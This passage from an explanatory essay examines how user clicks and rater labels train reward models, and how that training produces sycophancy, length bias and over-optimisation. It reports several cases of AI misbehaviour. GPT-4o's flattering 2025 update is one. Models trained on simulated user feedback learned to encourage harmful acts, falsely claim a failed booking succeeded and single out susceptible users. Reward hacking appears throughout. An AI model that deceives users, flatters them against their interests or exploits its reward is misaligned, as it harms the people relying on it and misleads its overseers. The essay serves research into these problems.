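Most users rate answers to their own questions. They know what they meant to ask, while Project Lily's contractors have to guess, but they also have a stake in the reply. Someone who asks whether they were right to shout at their sister would probably like to hear yes. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Paid raters are usually judging advice to a stranger, though they can favour agreeable answers too, according to research reviewed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

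Users also click before they know how the advice turned out. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit their job, they may give it a thumbs-up months before their savings run out. Paid raters don't know the outcome either, but the policy's writers can anticipate such cases and tell raters to mark down reckless encouragement.

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on experiments with 2,405 people. In some, participants read about a hypothetical conflict and saw a chatbot's response, and in another, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. A single sycophantic conversation made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, so the effect on their relationships may have been smaller.

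### Who clicks

Differences in who clicks can put the worse of two answers ahead, even if every click is honest. In an invented example, a developer shows answer A to 1,000 users and answer B to another 1,000. Users who click choose thumbs-up if they are satisfied and thumbs-down if they are not. Dissatisfied users click 2% of the time for both answers. Satisfied users click 1% of the time for A and 2% of the time for B, perhaps because B ends with a compliment that invites a response.

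| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up | 7 | 12 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 400 |
| Thumbs-down | 6 | 8 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of clicks | 54% | 60% |

B gets the higher rating even though A satisfied 100 more people. Showing each answer to a million users wouldn't change this, because the percentages would stay the same.

If q is the share of users an answer satisfies, u is the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and d is the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks, then:

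thumbs-up / thumbs-down = q / (1 − q) × u / d

Even if unhappy users are much more likely to click than happy ones, the ranking is unaffected as long as u/d is the same for every answer. The ranking can go wrong when happy users are more likely to click after some kinds of answer than after others. In the example, u/d is 0.5 for A and 1 for B.

Counting only thumbs-down would rank the two answers correctly here, with six for A and eight for B. That works because I assumed that dissatisfied users click at the same rate for both answers. A developer who sees only the clicks wouldn't know whether the rates were equal.

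Meta's researchers found this kind of uneven clicking in real data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did react to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up came to favour long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learned to favour flattery.

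The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict reactions from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. It can also predict them from how pleased the user sounded in earlier messages.

People's reasons for using a chatbot affect their feedback too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares a public collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people test models against each other, with one from a free service that people used for everyday tasks. The Arena conversations are shorter and contain more odd or badly defined requests. A developer that learned mainly from them would learn what pleases people who are trying out chatbots.

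Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to estimate the true share of satisfactory answers from a small number of clicks. They cite a deployed system where the share of good answers was 34% based on clicks alone and an estimated 83% after correction. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine times as likely to click as satisfied ones to produce this gap. The figures come from an earlier filing about their own method, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap usually is.

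Their simulation is easier to assess. They took a public dataset of answers that GPT-4 had scored, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users who were more likely to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on certain topics and when dissatisfied. The plain average of the clicks missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough information about how often users click. Without that information, similar methods missed by 22 to 33 points. This is because many combinations of quality and click rates produce the same counts, which is also a problem with Facebook's complaint figures.

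### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) describes users' complaints over the weekend and quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

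OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one way the company teaches models to apply the Model Spec.

In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

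OpenAI called this an early assessment and named other possible causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In some cases, memory had made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's post doesn't mention a comparison with a version that left out only the thumbs reward, which the company would have needed to isolate that reward's effect.

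Lambert goes further than OpenAI, inferring that the company trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the chatbot learned to exploit it because it was the easiest reward to increase. His inference fits OpenAI's account, but he had no inside information about the training. He also wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

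Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared its results with the old model's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it. The company gave more weight to the users' results than to the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

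The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they also relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people click thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, training on their clicks produces more flattery, and a test that counts those clicks shows an improvement.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. That is OpenAI's own measurement, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently.

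### How a second reward can reverse a ranking

Suppose the primary reward favours a frank answer, A, by an amount a, and the thumbs reward favours a flattering answer, B, by an amount b. If the developer adds the thumbs reward with weight w, A's overall lead is:

a − w × b

If A leads by a on the primary reward and B leads by b on thumbs, B wins when the weight on thumbs, w, is greater than a/b. For example, if A leads by 1 and B leads by 2, any weight above 0.5 puts B ahead, even though the primary reward itself hasn't changed.

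The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A starts with a lead of 1 over B, the thumbs reward reduces it by 0.6, and another change in the same update reduces it by 0.5. A still wins after either change alone, but B wins by 0.1 after both. OpenAI hasn't said that memory or fresher data worked this way, but its account describes the same pattern.

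### Training on simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, some researchers had warned about training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from other language models that played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the answers with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

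They tried four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy:** users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
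- **Politics:** users rewarded agreement, and the model learned to endorse even extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training. In a further test of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give most of the others appropriate advice, using clues in their descriptions to tell them apart. That would be much harder with paid raters, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can learn only what works on raters in general.

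The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful therapy answers, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model steered users away from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in models that had learned harmful behaviour.

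Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad answers, and they concede that the advice task was unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what can happen when a model is trained on such feedback, but not how often real people give it.

### Training on real reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on real users' reactions in a working product. They trained it to predict Love reactions, their term for the hearts that users can add to messages. The training data contained a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. An answer without a heart counted as a negative example, whether the user had disliked it or had just moved on.

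The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts. In all three, they gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score and 0.3 to a safety score, both based on paid annotators' judgements. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
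| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

If a developer added these scores for a single answer, with a weight of 0.1, a charming but less helpful answer would score higher only if its lead in predicted hearts was more than seven times its deficit in helpfulness. At a weight of 0.3, the lead would need to be only about 2.3 times the deficit. Meta applied each score to its own set of prompts, so the trade-off in training was less direct, but helpfulness still fell further at the higher weight. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both new versions.

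The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to 1,280, so well over 99% of answers still got no heart. The estimate for the moderate version is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many.

The new versions said "bye" more often because people tend to send hearts as a conversation ends. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing, and both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users who sent a heart to a farewell presumably didn't mean that they wanted conversations to end sooner.

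Hearts were also poor indicators of safety and truth. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety score to compensate. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

*WildReward* (2026) describes the same problem with refusals in feedback from users' next messages, such as complaints about errors. It added a step to check whether a refusal was justified before counting a complaint against it, and another to find implied approval. Both steps improved the reward model, so developers can learn from ordinary conversations if they check whether complaints are justified.

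Meta's later work on chat characters gave user reactions a smaller role. Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward and concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help choose which sample answers to train on. Yet the project aimed to increase user engagement, so users' behaviour should have been unusually close to what the developer wanted.

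Meta's twelfth version also showed what can happen when training optimizes a reward too far. A reward model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released it, one measure of engagement barely changed and another was 2.9% lower. The researchers cite this failure as a reason for caution with user reactions, though it isn't evidence against thumbs in particular, because the first reward model learned from more than thumbs.

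### What raters miss

Users can notice problems that neither the policy's writers nor the raters thought of. For example, a user in Lagos can tell at once that a US suicide hotline number is useless to them, and their thumbs-down could alert the developer that the policy lacks a rule for this.

Nie and colleagues found a similar gap in Meta's real conversations with users, though they don't credit thumbs ratings with revealing it. Their model answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and their reward model scored English answers to Hindi prompts higher than Hindi ones. The researchers built training data from these failures and collected extra preference labels to correct the reward model. The share of answers in the wrong language then fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

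Users also helped expose the GPT-4o problem, which OpenAI's evaluations had missed. Their public complaints and the company's own monitoring made it clear within days of the release. People who wrote about the update could say that the praise was excessive or inappropriate, which a thumbs-down can't express. They had also seen the same flattery in many answers, whereas a click rates only one.

Han and colleagues argue more broadly for learning from users, because paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote and may not want what users want. Hearts and thumbs-up also had some connection with lasting satisfaction. A new user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. A similar rise in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a similar rise in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. These are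 correlations, and people can keep using a chatbot because it flatters them, but the results suggest that the clicks aren't just noise.

The reward model also forecast users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to get hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A developer could use such a forecast to spot a version that people will dislike, without training the chatbot to raise the score.

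Other signals may capture the preferences of users who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 Mechanical Turk workers and used their webcams to track where they looked as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. The workers had agreed to take part, though, and many ordinary users would object to a chatbot that tracked their eyes. Even with better predictions of what people like, the developer would still have to check whether those preferences match its policy.

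A thumbs-down doesn't show by itself whether a response broke the developer's policy. One user may click it after receiving a useless hotline number, and another after the chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. Only someone who knows the policy can tell which of them has found a mistake.

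## Which labelling errors does training cancel, and which does it learn?

Training fits a reward model to all the labels together, without distinguishing mistaken labels from correct ones, so one rater's error matters only through its effect on the overall pattern. Some errors weaken that pattern, and others become part of what the model learns.

### Errors with no direction

Suppose 80% of attentive raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but tiredness and misclicks flip 20% of the labels at random. A keeps most of the labels that favoured it and gains a few that favoured B. If p is the share of attentive raters who prefer A and e is the error rate:

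share of labels for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If A would win 80% of comparisons without labelling errors, and 20% of labels are flipped at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A would still win at any error rate below 50%, but here its lead under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of 0.75 more precise but wouldn't bring it back to 1.39.

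When A's lead over B in the labels is smaller, training shifts the model less towards A. With the penalty weight β at 0.5, clean labels would multiply the odds of A over B by 16, while the noisy labels would multiply them by about 4.5. If every kind of label were equally noisy, the developer could largely make up for this by lowering β.

But random errors can change which answer wins when some qualities are harder to judge than others. Suppose a reward model adds scores for accuracy and warmth, and clean labels would put one answer ahead by 1.39 on accuracy and its rival ahead by 1 on warmth. The more accurate answer would win by 0.39. If raters flip 20% of the accuracy labels because facts are hard to check, but judge warmth without error, the accuracy lead shrinks to 0.75 and the more accurate answer loses by 0.25.

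Much of the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in individual raters' judgements may be random error, but the wording of the reactor prompts shifted ratings in one direction.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose that on one kind of question each rater independently picks the wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote of three raters is then wrong about 65% of the time, because all three are wrong 21.6% of the time and exactly two are wrong 43.2% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority wrong more often, whereas it would make the majority right more often if each rater were usually right.

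| Raters per pair | Majority is right, if each rater is right 80% of the time | Majority is wrong, if each rater is wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

If the developer trains on every label, the wrong answer leads by about 0.41 however many raters it hires. If it trains only on the majority vote from each group of 101 raters, the lead grows to about 3.9, so majority voting can turn a slight preference for the wrong answer into a near certainty.

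As in content moderation, a high overall figure can hide errors concentrated in one category. If these questions make up 5% of the data, and raters are right on 40% of them and 90% of everything else, overall fidelity is 87.5%. Yet the reward model can learn to prefer wrong answers throughout the category, because the prompt shows which questions belong to it.

The prompt and answers don't show whether a rater was in a bad mood, so the reward model can't learn to predict the errors that mood causes. If those errors don't favour one kind of answer over another, they only shrink the gaps between scores. The model learns an error when something in the text predicts it, even if the rater was reacting to something else.

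### A taste for length

Length is an easy feature for a reward model to learn. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and used each reward model to train a small language model. Only one of the datasets had labels from people hired to compare answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Raters | Upvotes on technical questions | Generated automatically |
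| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in word fragments | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for longer answers, about 0.23 in Bradley–Terry score. But the scores of the reward model trained on their labels were the most closely tied to length, and the language model's answers more than doubled in length after training. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, almost all of the improvement in reward disappeared.

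The reward models seem to have relied on length because they learned so little else. On most training pairs, they gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When they were confident, the longer answer tended to be the one raters had chosen, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. Raters may have had a good reason to prefer the longer answer each time, since it often contains more information. But length is easier to detect than whether the extra information is true or useful.

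The researchers balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won about equally often. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they were to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The judges may themselves have favoured longer answers, and reward models larger than those of 2023 may be better at detecting subtler qualities.

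### Agreeing with the user

A preference for agreement is harder to classify as an error, because users are often right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant.

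No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as a much larger reward model trained on the same data.

To test the preference more directly, the researchers wrote messages in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared replies that corrected the user with persuasive replies that agreed. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the agreeing reply below a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

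Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each reply that agreed with a misconception against one that corrected it and explained why. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by using another reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates. The result still shows that a group of honest raters can lean towards a wrong answer on questions where they can't recognise the right one.

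Newer work suggests that the lean towards agreeable answers is smaller and less uniform than the word "sycophancy" implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The paper covers Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries. The table shows the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

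| Claims by users | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Anthropic's crowdworkers and the Community Alignment annotators favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, as most policies would require. Arena voters did the reverse. The researchers conclude that it is too broad to say that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it.

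They also point out that raters who correctly prefer agreement can still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general, if most users' claims in the dataset are valid. OpenAI's reward model learned to reward refusals in a similar way, from unbalanced safety data.

### How training enlarges a small lean

Increasing an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56% raises its Bradley–Terry score by about 0.24. Suppose a chatbot agrees with mistaken users in 10% of its answers and the reward model gives agreement that extra 0.24. If training converges with β at 0.5, the chatbot will agree about 15% of the time. With the same labels but β at 0.1, which penalises straying from the starting model less, it will agree about 55% of the time.

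*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* finds that, under gentle optimisation, training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the increase also depends on the starting model, since there is little to amplify if that model would almost never agree.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average, because a few cases on which raters nearly all prefer correction can outweigh many on which they slightly prefer agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but only 5% on the tenth, where the correction prevents a poisoning. Agreement's average lead in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so training favours correction overall.

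The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and reduced it on the rest.

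The same training therefore corrects sycophancy on most questions and worsens it on a large minority. But the experiment doesn't establish that raters caused the bias toward agreement. A reward model that can't identify the capital of Australia could score "Sydney" higher because the user suggested it, even if every rater knew the answer was Canberra. The reward OpenAI added for thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update may have strengthened agreement in a similar way.

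Inappropriate agreement can also come from the written grading criteria, not only from raters. Bhattacharjee's team trained a small model with AI graders whose criteria stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

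### When raters apply different rules

In each pair so far, raters chose a wrong answer by mistake. But even when each rater applies their own criterion consistently, their combined labels can produce a ranking that none of them holds. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater was and which criterion they used.

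Suppose raters rank three answers to the same question. A is fully accurate but long, B is short with a small mistake, and C is medium-length with a serious mistake. The developer has asked for accurate and brief answers without specifying which quality matters more. Of the raters, 60% put accuracy first and rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 40% put brevity first and rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Accuracy raters (60%) choose | Brevity raters (40%) choose | Result |
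|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A wins 60% |
| A and C | A | C | A wins 60% |
| B and C | B | B | B wins 100% |

A beats both rivals, but the Bradley–Terry formula has to fit all three results with a single score for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it then ranks answers by their average share of wins. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival they are ranked above. A's average is 60%, B's is 70% and C's is 20%, so the formula ranks B first.

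B therefore comes first. If the developer collects equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.30 above A and A about 1.24 above C. The reward model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Its ranking of B, A, C matches neither group's, and it puts an answer with a mistake above an accurate one. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored 0.41 above B.

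Raters could manipulate a Borda count, as voters can. If the accuracy raters claimed to prefer C, which has the serious mistake, to B, which has the small one, B's average would drop to 40% and A would come first. They would be giving false labels to support the right policy.

The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up. Real datasets usually have one or two pairs per prompt, and the reward model fills in the rest from similar answers, so the example shows how pooling can go wrong but not how often. The researchers also proved that if raters differ only by random noise that affects every answer alike, the ranking follows the raters' average valuation, as in the first example with flipped labels.

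Even when everyone reports honestly, comparisons don't record how much the choice matters to each person. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students with low incomes. Suppose leaving it out is worth 1 point to 80% of users, while including it is worth 10 points to the other 20%. Including it is better by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

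Siththaranjan and colleagues used real labels from Anthropic's data, in which crowdworkers had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each set and on both together, without indicating in the combined data which question the raters had answered. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

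| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's results fell between those of the other two. A developer whose policy puts safety first would consider it wrong on a quarter of the jailbreaks. This could happen even if Anthropic's workers had answered both of their questions perfectly.

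The researchers found a statistical sign of the mixture. They trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, and measured how much of the variation the text explained. In one version, the text explained 89% of it for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two together. A low figure suggests that raters aren't all using the same criterion, though a developer can't tell from it which criteria they are using.

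### Pushing too hard

Training can damage a chatbot even if the labels contain no errors. A reward model is trained on a limited number of answers, and its scores for unfamiliar ones are guesses. The more strongly the developer trains against those scores, the more the chatbot favours answers that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point the reward keeps rising while the answers' true quality falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

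True quality is hard to measure with people because it would take fresh labels at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by replacing human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model, whose scores defined true quality. The researchers could then optimise answers against imperfect copies trained on the gold model's preferences, and use the gold model to score the results.

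They related the gold score to K, a measure of how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. It is the average of the log ratio in the penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used. The gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of K at first, then declined. A simple curve with this shape is:

true quality = a√K − bK

If a is 1 and b is 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 when K is 25 and returns to its starting level when K reaches 100. This experiment had no tired or confused raters, so better instructions couldn't have prevented the fall.

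Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that other researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained directly on preferences. It also notes that earlier studies rarely examined how far a developer can optimize with a given set of preference data.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains why rare errors are especially dangerous under strong optimisation. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers to mistaken users agree with them and half correct them. The reward model gives every correction a 1 and 99% of the agreeing answers a 0, but gives the remaining 1% a 3 because they are so charming. Corrections still score much higher on average. Under weaker optimisation, with β at 1, training reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to about 30%. Under stronger optimisation, with β at 0.25, that share rises to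 about 97%, because the few charming answers come to make up nearly all of the output.

A developer that tested this reward model on ordinary answers would find that it favours correction, and a lightly trained chatbot would confirm it.

### Recovering the rules from the labels

Training learns from patterns in the labels, so a developer can look for those patterns before training. Sharma's method and the one Buyl and colleagues used to weigh 21 principles both need a list of features to check, so neither can find a preference that nobody thought to list.

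In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) reverse Constitutional AI by starting from the labels and producing written principles that could explain them. They then have AI graders apply the principles to check whether they account for the raters' choices.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turned each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A program learned to describe each difference using about four features from a set of 32. A language model read example pairs and named each feature, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers dropped names that didn't fit new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

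They applied this to seven datasets. The features captured about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators had written reasons for their choices, and 60% of those reasons matched a feature present in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

Chatbot Arena voters' strongest preference was against refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and the researchers confirmed that the clearest examples were proper refusals of toxic requests, often compared with an unsafe answer. According to Movva and colleagues, *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed this preference.

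The researchers also trained a reward model on the Arena votes to test whether it would learn the raters' preferences. It picked the right answer in only 8.9% of the safety cases in a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its scores on other subjects didn't change significantly. Because only the labels had changed, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the raters' preferences caused the low score.

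Arena voters broke no instructions, since they were only saying which answer they liked. Their votes become errors when a developer with a policy of refusing such requests trains on them. Labels in other datasets become errors in the same way, and the datasets often contradict each other. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data, so a developer that combines these sources is mixing labels from raters with different criteria.

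### Checking the recovered rules against the policy

A list of recovered preferences is useful to a developer mainly when read alongside the written policy. The table compares some of Movva's findings with rules a developer might plausibly have.

| Rule in the policy | What the labels reward | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | Chatbot Arena: refusing costs 31 points | The labels oppose the rule |
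| Admit uncertainty | Anthropic: uncertainty or deflection costs 14 points | The labels may oppose the rule, or raters may be punishing evasion |
| Ask when a request is unclear | Anthropic: advice without a clarifying question gains 7 points | Depends on how many requests were unclear |
| Don't invent personal experience | Reddit: anecdotes and encouragement gain 10 points | The labels were fair to human writers but teach a chatbot the wrong thing |
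| Mention environmental impact where it matters | Community Alignment: stressing sustainability costs 34 points | The labels may be correct, but the reward model could apply them too widely |

The last finding shows why someone has to read the pairs. Annotators who marked down sustainability mostly placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain their labels. The researchers looked at the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Even if every label matched the policy, a reward model could still learn to mark down environmental advice for someone who wants it.

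The developer can settle doubtful cases by having the policy's writers judge a sample of the pairs that show a feature. Suppose one answer in each of 100 pairs admits uncertainty, and raters chose that answer in 35 of them. If the policy's writers choose it in 38, the raters' apparent dislike of uncertainty is nearly what the policy calls for. If they choose it in 70, the raters' preference is the opposite of what the policy calls for.

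A rule may also be missing from the results because the paired answers never differed on it. Movva and colleagues call the differences within pairs a dataset's *measurable preferences*, which they can list before anyone labels the pairs. People in the PRISM and Community Alignment projects had the same instructions for starting conversations, but PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and Community Alignment prompted one model for answers with diverse values. PRISM's pairs differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed in content. Community Alignment's labels could therefore teach a model little about when to refuse, however good the raters were.

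This kind of audit works poorly in areas where a developer may need it most. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because their method is unlikely to detect whether an answer is right. With only 32 features for a whole dataset, a rule that applies to one conversation in 10,000 will probably not get its own feature. The method also uses only the answers, not the user's prompt, so it might show that raters like answers with a suicide hotline number but would have trouble detecting that the number was for the wrong country.

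## What makes labels follow the policy more closely?

A developer that finds a gap between its labels and its policy can change the raters, the instructions, the question or the checks. The right change depends on the cause of the gap. Adding raters won't fix labels that are wrong because everyone misreads a rule. Clarifying the rule could, but it won't help if raters are guessing to beat a time limit.

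### Test cases from the policy's authors

A developer first has to know how large the gap is, which it can measure by mixing gold items into the raters' ordinary work.

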